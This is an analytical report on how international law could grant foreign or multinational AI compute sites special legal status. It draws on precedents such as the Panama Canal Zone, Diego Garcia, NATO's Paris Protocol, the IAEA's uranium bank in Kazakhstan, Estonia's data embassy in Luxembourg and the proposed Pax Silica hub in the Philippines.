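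The United States used those powers to build a small American society, with its own governor, courts, police, schools and shops. The zone cut Panama in two, and Panamanian merchants complained that its shops took their customers. On 9 January 1964 Panamanian students tried to fly their flag beside the American one at a school in the zone, and someone tore the Panamanian flag in a scuffle. About 21 Panamanians and four American soldiers died in several days of rioting. Panama broke off diplomatic relations, and by the end of the year President Johnson had offered to negotiate a new treaty.

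The negotiations lasted until 1977, when President Carter and General Omar Torrijos signed two treaties. One abolished the zone in October 1979 and handed over the canal at the end of 1999. The other, which has no end date, declares the canal neutral and lets the United States act to keep it neutral. The US Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than required.

The perpetual grant of nearly sovereign power over the Panama Canal Zone lasted 76 years, and a much narrower right to keep the canal open continued after the grant ended. The comparison with Guantánamo suggests that location and visibility mattered more than the wording of the agreements. Guantánamo is a fenced site in a corner of Cuba and holds nothing that Cuba needs, while the Canal Zone ran past Panama's capital and contained the country's most valuable asset.

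### Diego Garcia

After the Chagos opinion, Britain tried to exchange its title for a secure lease. Under the treaty of May 2025, Britain recognises Mauritius as sovereign over the whole archipelago, and Mauritius authorises Britain to run Diego Garcia. Britain would pay £165 million a year for three years, £120 million a year for the next ten, and then an amount linked to inflation. It would also pay separate sums for development and for the displaced islanders.

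The controls show how much a tenant can obtain, and would leave Mauritius with less say over the base than Italy has over Sigonella. Britain would have unrestricted use of the base and decide who may enter. Nobody could build within 24 nautical miles of Diego Garcia, or station foreign forces on the other islands, without British consent. Britain would promptly tell Mauritius about any armed attack on a third state launched from the island, but would not need its permission.

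The treaty has stalled because it lacks the support of the United States, which did not sign it. Britain wanted that support because a British–American agreement of 1966 provides that the islands will remain under British sovereignty. The United States first gave its support and then withdrew it, amid quarrels over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let it attack Iran from the island, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026). The necessary legislation failed to pass in the British parliament, and in September 2026 the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that the deal could not go ahead without American backing.

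Earlier that month, the government avoided promising to bring the legislation back, in an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026). It has also rejected a bill, brought by opponents of the transfer, that centres on the islanders' self-determination (Llewelyn, *Draft law to 'end fog of uncertainty' over Chagos Islands rejected*, 2026). The House of Lords has postponed its detailed examination of that bill until 2027 (allAfrica, *Chagos*, 2026). Britain therefore still administers the islands under a title that the International Court of Justice considers unlawful. Weller's article treats the lease as already settled, which makes the Chagos solution look more secure than it is.

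### What a willing host could grant for a compute site

An independent state under no threat could lawfully grant a great deal. International courts have accepted since the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, which concerned passage through Germany's Kiel Canal, that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees by treaty to limit it. The host could cede an uninhabited plot outright if its constitution allowed. Norway, which has plenty of hydropower, probably couldn't cede part of its mainland, but it might lease the same plot and, subject to its constitution's limits on transferring power, grant these rights:

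- exclusive use of the site, and inviolability for the server halls and everything stored in them;
- jurisdiction over the controller's staff, including company employees;
- a right to electricity, water and data cables, and to export the chips at the end;
- permission for commercial work, in express words;
- a fixed term that the host can cut short only on a few listed grounds.

These are inferences from the base treaties, because no state has granted such a package for AI. The older texts offer no model for permitting commercial work, since both the Guantánamo lease and Appendix O restrict it.

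A host state bound by a human rights treaty remains responsible for its own decisions about the site. It also cannot authorise the tenant to do what it has promised other states not to do. If the host had joined a treaty limiting AI training, for example, it would have to write those limits into the lease.

A lasting grant needs consent that later governments will find hard to disown. The officials who agreed to the detachment of Chagos and to the Panama treaty either depended on the other side or did not represent the country, and neither deal lasted. Greenland's deal has a better chance because its own parliament voted for it. A referendum would provide even stronger consent and would cost little compared with the site.

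Rent matters too, because it gives the host a reason to keep the agreement. The payments to Cuba and Panama became insultingly small, whereas the proposed rent for Diego Garcia is about $135 million a year. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate, a 100-megawatt site earns that much in about three weeks, so a controller could afford a generous rent. It could also tie the rent to the site's computing capacity, so that the host gains from each new generation of chips.

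Long terms made the older leases unpopular, and a compute site does not need them. A 25-year lease would cover about five generations of chips and much of the building's working life. A minister can defend that to voters more easily than 99 years, and the controller would give up little. If an ally's money or chips are essential to the site, the controller should have that ally sign as well, so that the ally cannot later block the arrangement the way the United States has blocked the Chagos treaty.

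## How can several states hold one site together?

A SOFA normally deals with one foreign state at a time. If Britain, Canada and Japan ran a compute site in Norway together and all three signed the electricity contract, a supplier with an unpaid bill would have to pursue each government. A government that left the group could also ask for its servers back.

States that hold a site together usually create a joint body with legal personality, which means it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. But such a body has no criminal law or courts of its own, so the agreement must specify whose law applies to its staff. It also cannot bring a case at the International Court of Justice, which hears only cases between states, so it needs another way to settle disputes with the host state.

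### The Paris Protocol of 1952

NATO's members faced these problems when they set up joint military headquarters. They addressed them in a protocol to the NATO SOFA, signed in Paris on 28 August 1952. The text is in the Canada Treaty Series' *Protocol on the Status of International Military Headquarters* (2024).

Article 10 gives legal personality to each supreme headquarters, such as SHAPE, which commands allied forces in Europe. Lower headquarters act on its behalf. Article 4 transfers most of the sending state's rights and duties to the supreme headquarters, but not the right to try people. That right belongs to the military authorities of the state whose military law, "if any", applies to the person. At the Norwegian site, a British sergeant would remain under British military law and a Canadian sergeant under Canadian law.

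The words "if any" leave a gap for civilians. An engineer the headquarters hires directly is normally under no country's military law, so only the host could prosecute under these rules, and the headquarters could do little more than dismiss the engineer. The Japanese staff would have no status, because the protocol, like the SOFA, leaves out the forces and citizens of countries outside NATO.

The headquarters' property is well but not fully protected. Under Article 11, nobody may seize it to satisfy a court judgment, except in criminal and customs investigations, so Norwegian police could argue for taking a server as evidence. Article 13 makes archives and official documents inviolable. If the host doubts that something qualifies, the headquarters must check it in front of a host representative.

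That check would not work well for model weights, because nobody can identify a file of a trillion numbers by looking at it. The site could instead give the host a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, and later show that the codes match.

Article 9 sets out how a headquarters' assets are divided when it closes, unless NATO's council decides otherwise. The members share the proceeds from assets bought with joint funds, in proportion to what each paid towards capital costs. The host has priority to buy the buildings if it matches the best outside offer. Land the host lent without charge is returned to the host, and the members share any gain or loss in its value.

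If Britain had paid half the capital costs of the Norwegian site, Canada 30% and Japan 20%, a sale of the chips for $1 billion would bring them $500 million, $300 million and $200 million. The same rule makes no sense for the weights. Selling them to the highest bidder could be dangerous, and giving each member a copy would triple the number of places from which someone could steal them. The members would need to settle in the compute agreement, in advance, whether to delete the weights, copy them or leave them with a trustee.

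### The move out of France

In 1966, France decided to remove allied headquarters and American forces from its soil. Article 16 of the protocol allows a state to leave it on a year's notice while remaining in the SOFA, and France did so. SHAPE moved from Rocquencourt, near Paris, to Casteau in Belgium, where it opened on 31 March 1967 as the notice period ended.

The move was quick partly because Belgium had already joined the protocol, so most of SHAPE's legal status was already in place there. SHAPE used its legal personality to sign a supplementary agreement with Belgium in May 1967, some weeks after opening there. The alliance's political headquarters took longer. Ministers chose Belgium in June 1966, but the convention granting land in Brussels for a provisional seat dates from 6 October 1967, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation de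 la Convention* (1968).

The clauses on money and disputes are harder to assess. A senator told the Senate Committee on Finance that France paid its 14 allies $17.5 million for the NATO headquarters in Paris. It is unclear whether the payment followed the formula in Article 9. The protocol covers only military headquarters, so it did not govern the payment if the money was for the political headquarters. As under the SOFA, disputes go to NATO's council, which decides by consensus, and France still sat on it. France also seems to have let the headquarters take their files and equipment, so the bans on seizure were not really tested.

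France stayed outside the protocol for about half a century. In 2015–16, the French Senate considered a bill to rejoin and described it as the logical next step after France's return to NATO's command structure.

A coalition could copy the most useful feature of this episode by having several possible hosts ratify one protocol before it builds anything. If one host then ended the arrangement, the coalition could move the chips to another without negotiating their legal status from the beginning, though it would still need a building with power there.

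### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, owns a stock of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The stock is for countries that cannot get reactor fuel on the market. It was 90 tonnes in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation*.

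The two sides signed their host-state agreement on 27 August 2015. The text in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) separates ownership from operation. The IAEA owns the uranium and its cylinders, while a Kazakh company with a Kazakh licence stores and moves them. Kazakh law applies except where the agreement provides otherwise. The main exceptions and duties would interest anyone drafting an agreement for a compute site:

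- Kazakhstan may not search, confiscate or expropriate the IAEA's property, whoever is holding it. The IAEA's archives are inviolable too, and their definition includes computer data, which is closer to model weights than anything in the 1952 text.
- Kazakh officials need the IAEA director general's consent to reach the uranium, except for safety and security inspections and emergencies. The operator can do its agreed work without asking. It must record every such visit and report it to the IAEA.
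- Kazakhstan guards the site and must keep its safety and security rules up to the IAEA's standards, by changing its law if necessary. The IAEA can add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.
- If electricity or another service fails, Kazakhstan must treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of its most important government institutions.

IAEA officials are immune from arrest in Kazakhstan, but Kazakh citizens among them have immunity only for their official acts. The operator's employees, who handle the uranium every day, are not on the list of protected people. The director general must waive an immunity that would obstruct justice if the waiver would not harm the IAEA's interests. If Kazakhstan thinks someone has abused an immunity, the two sides consult and can then go to arbitration.

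Arbitration is also the final step in other disputes. Each side chooses one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a seat is still vacant after six months at either stage, the president of the International Court of Justice fills it, so a year could pass before the tribunal is complete. That delay may be tolerable for uranium in cylinders, but the agreement for a compute site would need an emergency arbitrator who could order the power back on within days.

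A host-state agreement does not bind the host's neighbours, which matters if the host is landlocked. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* reported that the IAEA's board approved the fuel bank agreement with Kazakhstan together with a transit agreement. According to NS Energy, Russia signed the transit agreement in June 2015, and it covers uranium and equipment travelling to and from the bank. The coalition could fly chips to a compute site, but the site's data cables might cross a neighbour's land, and the coalition would want a similar commitment from that neighbour about the cables.

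The host-state agreement came into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. No such notice seems to have become public, so the agreement should renew at the end of January 2027. Either side can also end it on a year's notice if the other commits a serious breach. If Kazakhstan commits the breach, it pays to move the bank abroad.

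This uneventful record is only modest evidence that the protections work, because Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country and would gain little by seizing 90 tonnes. A host with few advanced chips of its own would have much more reason to seize a large cluster.

The operating model also suits a compute site poorly, because an engineer who maintains servers may be able to copy the weights, while a Kazakh worker who moves a cylinder cannot copy it. A coalition could let a local company run the power and cooling, but would want its own staff in the server halls. It would also want to narrow the exceptions for inspections and emergencies. For example, it could let firefighters enter at once but require an escort and a search for storage devices on the way out.

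### Germany's plan for an enrichment plant

In May 2007, Germany proposed a uranium enrichment plant on land that the IAEA would administer. Enrichment makes reactor fuel but can also make material for bombs, so the hope was that countries would buy from a shared plant instead of building their own. Germany's *To Ensure Access to Nuclear Fuel Supply and Enrichment Services* (2008) describes a commercial plant owned by interested states or their companies. The host state would grant the IAEA enough immunities to protect the plant from any interference.

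The plan divided the work among three parties. According to *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the member states' company would finance and manage the plant. The IAEA would regulate it, handling licensing, inspection, enforcement, and import and export controls. The technology would be a "black box" that only its supplier could open, so neither the owners nor the IAEA would learn how to build centrifuges.

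It was less clear how much sovereignty the host would lose. World Nuclear News' *German multilateral enrichment project up for discussion* reported that the IAEA would receive sovereign rights over donated land. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, compared the site's status to that of the UN in New York, according to Dawn's *Enrichment under UN monitoring proposed*. That status would be a much smaller concession, because the UN's headquarters is inviolable but remains American territory.

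Nobody built the plant, and there was no single decision to reject it. UNIDIR doubted that a host could be found, since the host had to be politically stable, have good infrastructure and no enrichment plant of its own, and be willing to give up control of some land. In January 2010, an American under-secretary of state expressed scepticism about internationally controlled enrichment centres. A second UNIDIR study, also titled *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, reported in 2011 that governments had pursued four of about a dozen rival proposals. Germany's was not one of the four.

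Many countries without enrichment plants also suspected that the existing suppliers wanted to form a cartel. Six of the 35 members of the IAEA's board abstained in the December 2010 vote on the uranium bank, even though it took no rights away from anyone, and Iran's representative said it would lead to "nuclear apartheid". Governments that own few AI chips might react the same way to a shared compute site if they had to give up building their own.

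Russia's simpler scheme did go ahead in 2007, when Russia set up an enrichment centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, as an ordinary Russian company. Kazakhstan bought 10% and Ukraine joined later, but Russia keeps at least 51%. Foreign shareholders get guaranteed uranium or a share of the profits, but no access to the technology. No state had to hand over land or accept a new regulator. The equivalent for AI would be an American cluster in which allies buy shares and receive computing time. This would be easy to set up, but the allies would depend on American goodwill.

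### Inspectors and operators

A consortium needs legal control of a site, whereas an inspectorate needs only legal access to it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor how states regulate advanced AI and a separate American-led partnership to train it.

| | Inspectorate | Consortium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it works | Every declared site, in many countries | One site, or a few |
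| Best source of its status | A general treaty with the same terms everywhere | An agreement with each host |
| What its staff need | Quick visas, immunity for official acts, private communications | Long-term residence, work permits, a rule on who tries crimes |
| What it owns on site | Cameras, seals and measuring equipment | Chips, weights and perhaps buildings |
| How a host can obstruct it | By refusing entry or rejecting inspectors | By cutting power or refusing work permits |

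Kazakhstan accepted the IAEA's general agreement on privileges and immunities in April 1998, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, long before the bank existed. But immunity does not guarantee access. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, a state can object to particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. An AI treaty could cap the number of such objections each year.

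The inviolability of a jointly held site can keep out inspectors as well as police. The host could not admit inspectors without the consortium's consent, so the consortium's agreement with the host should give that consent in advance, much as the Kazakh agreement lists the visits that need no permission.

One body could do both jobs, as the IAEA does in Oskemen, where it applies safeguards to its own uranium. Its inspectors count cylinders there, which leaves little room for bias. An AI agency that trained models while inspecting its rivals' data centres would have a stronger conflict of interest, since its inspectors might see techniques that its engineers could use. The agency in the draft treaty on chip consolidation would have a milder conflict if it reran other parties' computing work at its own facility. Another body could inspect that facility, or the agency could let each party send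 observers.

### A draft for a joint compute site

For a military site inside NATO, the Paris Protocol would need the fewest changes. Article 14 lets NATO's council extend it to other military organisations under the North Atlantic Treaty, and the council has done so for specialised centres such as the one for cyber defence in Tallinn. A NATO computing centre could probably get the same status. It would also need a rule for civilian engineers, perhaps that each member state will prosecute its own citizens for stealing model weights if the host state waives its right to do so.

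A civilian coalition would do better to start from the Kazakh agreement, which does not depend on anyone's military law and allows for outside arbitration. It could use the Paris formula to divide the chips. It could also follow the German plan in having a company run the site and a separate agency regulate it, without asking the host to hand over the administration of its land.

These texts mainly protect the site from its host and do little to protect the members from one another. At a joint compute site, however, the most likely thief may be an engineer sent by a partner government. The German black box would solve this by letting one supplier run the machines while the others submit work and receive results, but the others would have to trust that supplier. The members could instead encrypt the stored weights and divide the key so that nobody could decrypt them alone. This would protect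 the weights better in storage than in use, because the chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model.

The members also need a rule for deciding what to train. If every member has a veto, as on NATO's council, one government can leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Under majority voting, a government might have to pay for a model it considers dangerous. The coalition could avoid some of these disputes by giving each member a share of ordinary computing time and requiring unanimity only for the largest training runs.

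## Have computing sites already been given a foreign legal status?

So far, only computing sites used for storing data have received a foreign legal status. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a treaty that stops Luxembourg's police and courts from searching or seizing them. In 2026 the United States sought embassy-style protection for a 4,000-acre industrial hub in the Philippines, and the Philippine agency that owns the land refused.

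### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

Estonia wanted its state records to survive a cyberattack or an invasion. Patrick Houtsch, a Luxembourg official, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have rented space in a public cloud but would not have had the same guarantees, and he called the immunity "the innovative part".

The two countries signed their agreement on 20 June 2017. The text appears, with the Luxembourg government's explanation, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve it. The preamble places the agreement "in the spirit" of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations but admits that the convention is "not sufficient" for hosting data. The government's explanation is blunter: the site is not an embassy, and the convention does not apply to it. Estonia therefore depends on what the agreement's ten short articles provide:

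- Luxembourg may not search or seize the premises, and its officials need the approval of Estonia's representative to enter. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures.
- The equipment and software licences that Estonia installs are immune "from every form of legal process".
- Everything Estonia stores there counts as its archives, which are inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send data by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg may not censor them.
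- Luxembourg must supply the space in full working order, for rent, and protect it as well as it protects itself. If communications fail for reasons beyond anyone's control, the site gets the same priority as an embassy.
- Three arbitrators settle any dispute that the governments cannot. If a seat is still empty three months after a request for arbitration, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it.
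- Either side can end the agreement on 24 months' notice.

Two years is longer than the six to twelve months in most base agreements, and is roughly the time it takes to build a replacement compute site. After the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect the equipment and data like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. The drafters were presumably thinking of an occupied Estonia with rival governments. A coalition could use the same rule if one of its members had a coup.

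This agreement does not place the data embassy under Estonian law, although people often describe data embassies that way. International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law, and no article excludes Luxembourg law from the premises. If a faulty Estonian battery injured a local technician, Luxembourg law would presumably govern liability, but no bailiff could seize the servers to pay the damages.

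The agreement would leave large gaps in protection for an AI cluster. It gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could arrest the engineers on their way to work. It protects equipment only if Estonia owns it, but companies own most AI chips. Article 7 also forbids any use incompatible with the agreement's purpose of hosting Estonian data and information systems. Training a model for the Estonian government might fit that purpose, but selling computing time to a bank would be hard to defend.

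Protection for stolen weights is also weak. The Vienna Convention protects an embassy's archives "wherever they may be". The 2017 agreement lacks those words and defines the archives as what Estonia stores in the premises. If an engineer copied weights to a private drive and the police found the drive in a flat, the guest state would have to argue that the copy was still part of its archives.

The agreement would suit a backup copy of the weights much better. A model with a trillion parameters is about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a site built for a small country's databases could probably store several such models. A coalition that feared losing its main site could keep encrypted copies at another site under an agreement with almost the same text.

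### Monaco, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021 for a second copy of its government cloud. Luxembourg had already hosted data centres for international organisations, so it had experience protecting another body's servers.

Bahrain used a national law instead of a treaty. A 2018 decree covers foreign customers, including private companies, who store data in Bahraini data centres. Their data come under the law and courts of the customer's own country if Bahrain has approved that country. The building, the staff and the electricity supply stay under Bahraini law. Bahrain therefore does not have to negotiate with each government, but it can repeal the decree without anyone's consent, whereas Luxembourg must give Estonia two years' notice before ending their treaty.

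Saudi Arabia has proposed the most ambitious version. On 14 April 2025 its communications regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would allow data centres to host a foreign entity's data, applications, infrastructure and services under foreign law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft describes three kinds of hub:

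- A private hub holds only the data of a foreign state, the "guest country", which must first make a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. The hub operates under the guest's law, and the guest has to make sure that it complies with international law, as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains.
- An extended hub builds on the same arrangement but brings in private data centres.
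- A virtual hub is a Saudi data centre whose provider holds customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state, much as in Bahrain.

The extended hub would matter most for AI, because a company might be able to run a training cluster there under, say, American law. But the draft reserves Saudi Arabia's power to defend its security and sovereignty and to end a hub's status, after which the guest would have 120 days to retrieve its data, about a sixth of Estonia's notice period. The guest could easily copy its model weights in that time and perhaps pack its chips, but without spare space elsewhere it would have nowhere to run them.

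*Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a note by another law firm, CMS, warned of tension between companies' home laws and Saudi national interests. Under the reserved powers, Saudi Arabia would decide such conflicts itself. Consultation on the draft closed on 14 May 2025. CMS's later guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, records that the draft had not become law and that, despite its title, it does not regulate AI.

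Some governments now connect the idea with AI computing. In February 2025 France and the UAE announced plans for a large AI campus in France and for "virtual data embassies" in both countries, without settling what legal protection the embassies would have. In 2026 the World Economic Forum published a non-binding framework for such arrangements, which may help governments use the same terms.

### When the host breaks its promise

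Critics of data embassies argue that legal status cannot replace physical control. A host that breaks the agreement still controls the building, the power supply and the police. The risk to Estonia is small because its site in Luxembourg holds copies of data. If Luxembourg seized the servers, Estonia would lose a backup, and encryption could keep Luxembourg from reading it.

An AI cluster is more exposed because its chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, and few controllers would have a spare cluster of the same size. A treaty with the host also would not have stopped the drones that damaged Amazon's data centres during the war with Iran.

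The criticism applies less to everyday threats, because most of them come from officials who obey the law. A tax inspector, bankruptcy judge or prosecutor in Luxembourg would normally stay out of Estonia's site because the treaty requires it. Inviolability works well in countries that keep their treaties, so a controller should probably build only in those countries.

### Control without a treaty

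A state can also direct a foreign site through the company that runs it. American companies accounted for 18% of the 775 foreign data center projects that Richardson and colleagues studied but 48% of their investment value, so American firms tend to run the larger sites. The US government did not need a status agreement with each host to gain influence over those sites.

The United States can influence a site without sending officials there, through laws such as the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American providers control abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent, though he said it had not happened. The American government can also attach conditions to export licences for chips, or impose sanctions that force a company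 to drop a customer.

Under this kind of control, the host can still enforce its own laws at the site. German prosecutors with a warrant can remove a server from an American company's data centre in Frankfurt. If the US government ordered the same company to cut off a German customer, a German court might order it to continue the service, and the company would face punishment in one country or the other. The host could also later require a local operator without breaking any base treaty. A data embassy, by contrast, keeps the host's officials out but gives the guest no power over anyone else's servers.

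### The hub at New Clark City

New Clark City is a planned city in Tarlac province, north of Manila, on land that was once part of the military reservation around Clark Air Base. The land belongs to the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a Philippine state agency that turns former American bases into commercial property.

In April 2026 the Philippines joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. It was the 13th member, and by July President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. was calling the coalition "23-member strong", according to Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. The coalition's first big project is a 4,000-acre industrial hub (about 16 square kilometres) at New Clark City.

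According to the Daily Tribune's *Clark AI hub seen breaking ground before 2028* (2026), the legal basis was a proposal that the BCDA sent on 9 April to Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state for economic affairs. The proposal called the site a "Pax Silica Coordination Office". In its own announcement, which did not mention immunity, the BCDA promised two years without lease payments as an "unconditional in-kind contribution", with the rent after that to be set in a later agreement.

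The American account was very different. The two governments signed their initial deal on 16 April. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reposted by Slashdot, reported that the Philippines had given the site to the United States, which would occupy it rent-free and administer it as a special economic zone. The hub would have diplomatic immunity like an embassy's and operate under "U.S. common law". In an interview on 14 May, Helberg called the land a "very unique gift" and said the United States would take custody of it and treat it much like diplomatic premises, according to Hiyaw's *Group denounces Marcos' 'gift' of 4k acres to US' Pax Silica scheme*.

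Four days later Helberg visited the site with American investors and the BCDA's head, Joshua Bingcang. According to the Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026), Helberg indicated that diplomatic status was still negotiable, but Bingcang said the Americans had already asked for it and his government had refused. *U.S. Pax Silica AI hub in Tarlac to operate under PH laws* (Campued, 2026) quotes Bingcang as promising a "regular business development contract" with "no special arrangement". Helberg wanted more because, he said, investors would spend billions of dollars and needed protection that would "outlive administrations" in both countries.

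Munoz (2026) writes in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance* that Helberg later disputed the reports about immunity, saying they had taken his words out of context. That is hard to reconcile with his interview of 14 May. But Munoz, a Philippine Army officer, also says the American side agreed to operate without immunity or extraterritoriality, so Washington may have dropped the request by August. In July Helberg gave Seth another interview to answer fears that the hub would erode Philippine jurisdiction.

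The hub is only partly a computing project. The interested companies work in manufacturing, robotics, electronics, renewable energy and water management, and Munoz sees the presence of the chairman of Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, as the clearest sign of real momentum. The case still matters for compute sites because the US government asked for the legal protection that the controller of an AI cluster would want. The Next Web calls the scale of the requested protection unprecedented for an overseas commercial facility.

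### Why Manila said no

Bingcang's stated reason was that the BCDA can lease land only under Philippine statutes. He warned that going beyond them would be unlawful and could end the project before construction began. Accounts differ slightly on which statutes apply, though Philippine courts enforce all of them. Campued names the Investors' Lease Act and the law that created the BCDA, while The Star's *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub* (2026) names the Special Economic Zone Act and the BCDA law.

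Since 2025 the lease law has allowed foreign investors to rent land for up to 99 years, the original term of the 1947 American bases agreement. The United States could therefore hold the site for a long time, but as a tenant. It is the "master lessee", although the BCDA will screen and approve the companies that move in, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer.

A commercial lease also avoids the legislature, and Munoz writes that Bingcang wanted an arrangement that needed no action by Congress. The Philippine constitution bans foreign military bases, troops and facilities unless a treaty approved by the Senate allows them. The Senate rejected such a treaty in 1991, which ended permanent American bases in the country. An ordinary industrial estate clearly falls outside the ban, but an estate with embassy-like immunity, run by the American government on former base land, would likely face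 a lawsuit.

The request for American common law was also vague, because most common law in the United States belongs to the individual states. The agreement would have had to choose one state's law, such as New York's. Abu Dhabi's financial centre offers investors common law without giving power to a foreign government, because Emirati legislation applies English common law there and local courts enforce it. The Philippines would need a new statute to do the same. Another option is an investment treaty, which the two countries don't have. It would let American companies take the Philippine government to arbitration, which would give investors much of the durability that Helberg wants.

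Immunity would not have solved the hub's electricity problem either. Munoz puts its expected needs at 5,000 megawatts, as much as fifty large AI sites of 100 megawatts each and more than a third of peak demand on the Luzon grid. The Chinese state's grid company owns 40% of the firm that runs the Philippine transmission network. Munoz recommends generating power inside the hub, but the solar project a Saudi company is planning there would have a capacity of only 500 megawatts.

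### The protests and President Trump's visit

The Philippine government has defended the hub mainly by citing the jobs it would create. An estimate given at a Senate hearing in August was about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* (2026). The BCDA has also cited a figure of about 130,000 jobs.

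Opponents fear that the hub will displace farmers and the indigenous Aeta people and strain the water supply. The site's history adds to their suspicion. Analysts told Radio Free Asia (*Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains*, 2026) that the hub symbolically returns the United States to the site of its largest overseas bases. Protesters rallied in Manila on 4 July. Activists quoted by Hiyaw called the land grant a "total sell out" of Philippine territory, and Bulatlat (2026) reported that the BCDA's denials did not reassure them.

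President Marcos made the hub central to the technology plans in his annual address on 27 July. At that point the government seemed set on signing a framework agreement in November, according to *Gov't pushes Pax Silica as Marcos Jr. puts project at center* (Silvestre, 2026). President Trump arrived in Manila on 17 November, but the American ambassador told reporters, "There'll be no signing", and Marcos said the hub was not on the agenda. *Marcos* (Docot, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch estimate that about 6,000 people joined the protests in Manila and that police detained at least 245.

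It is unclear whether the protests delayed the deal. In May Helberg told Reuters that the governments had two years to agree on the long-term terms (Interaksyon, *US, Philippines to reach deal on economic security zone*, 2026), so they can miss a date in November without breaking any commitment. After the visit Marcos publicly questioned the protests (Silvestre, *Marcos Jr. questions Pax Silica protests as lawmaker calls for skills training*, 2026). His office invited students to submit a position paper on the hub. Opponents asked the government to publish the draft agreement first, and Smith agrees, since people can't usefully comment on a text they can't read. Trade officials were still aiming to finish the framework by the end of the year.

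Smith mentions a separate cloud partnership, announced by the White House during the visit, that includes a plan to modernise the Philippine defence cloud. If American companies carry out that plan, Washington could gain more influence over Philippine military computing than it would have had at New Clark City, without any special status for land.

### How these sites compare with bases

The table compares the four arrangements with an ordinary foreign base and the British areas in Cyprus. The Saudi row describes a draft, and the Philippine row relies on the BCDA's description of the hub.

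| | Who can try the staff | Protection from search and seizure | Commercial use | How the host can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia's site in Luxembourg | Luxembourg | Strong for the premises, state-owned equipment and stored data | Probably not | 24 months' notice |
| Foreign customers' data in Bahrain | Bahrain | Customer's home law governs the data, not the building | Yes | By changing its law |
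| Private hub in Saudi Arabia | Depends on the agreement with the guest state | Guest's law applies, subject to Saudi security powers | No, only a state's data | 120 days to retrieve data |
| New Clark City | The Philippines | None beyond ordinary Philippine law | Yes | Under the terms of the lease |
| SOFA base | Both states, under rules on who goes first | Varies, but strong in Germany | Mostly not | Usually 6 to 12 months' notice |
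| Akrotiri and Dhekelia | British-run courts, in most cases | Full, because Britain governs the land | Limited by Appendix O | No right to end it |

Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia covers only premises, machines and data, so an Estonian technician working in Luxembourg lacks the legal status that a SOFA gives an American soldier in Germany. Rules for a government-run AI cluster could combine the two kinds of agreement, since a clause on inviolable archives does not conflict with a clause on criminal jurisdiction.

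Luxembourg, Bahrain and the Philippines have not come close to granting a sovereign area. All three have kept title to the land and the power to prosecute the people who work on it. Luxembourg granted the most immunity, but to a small site with a purely governmental purpose. The Philippines offered generous land and rent terms for a huge commercial site but refused any immunity. Hosts may be willing to protect another state's files but not its businesses, though these cases are too few to establish that.

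The Philippine refusal also applied only to the hub. Under the 2014 defence agreement, American forces already use parts of Philippine military bases rent-free and have operational control over what they build there. A compute cluster serving those forces could probably be built on one of those bases under the existing agreements, although its contractors would have no special status.

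## Which arrangement would suit which compute site?

A government that runs a compute site on an ally's soil would probably do best with an adapted status-of-forces agreement. Most other controllers need a less extensive arrangement, and hardly any need a sovereign area. No state has put a large AI cluster under any of these regimes, so the conclusions here about how one would work are inferences from treaty texts and the history of military bases.

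### A site the size of Abilene

The test case is a site about as big as OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, the third largest known AI data centre in operation. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites by satellite, lists 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment, a cost of $31.2 billion and computing capacity equal to about a million H100 chips. The site uses newer chips, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, which implies about 400,000 of them in some 5,500 racks.

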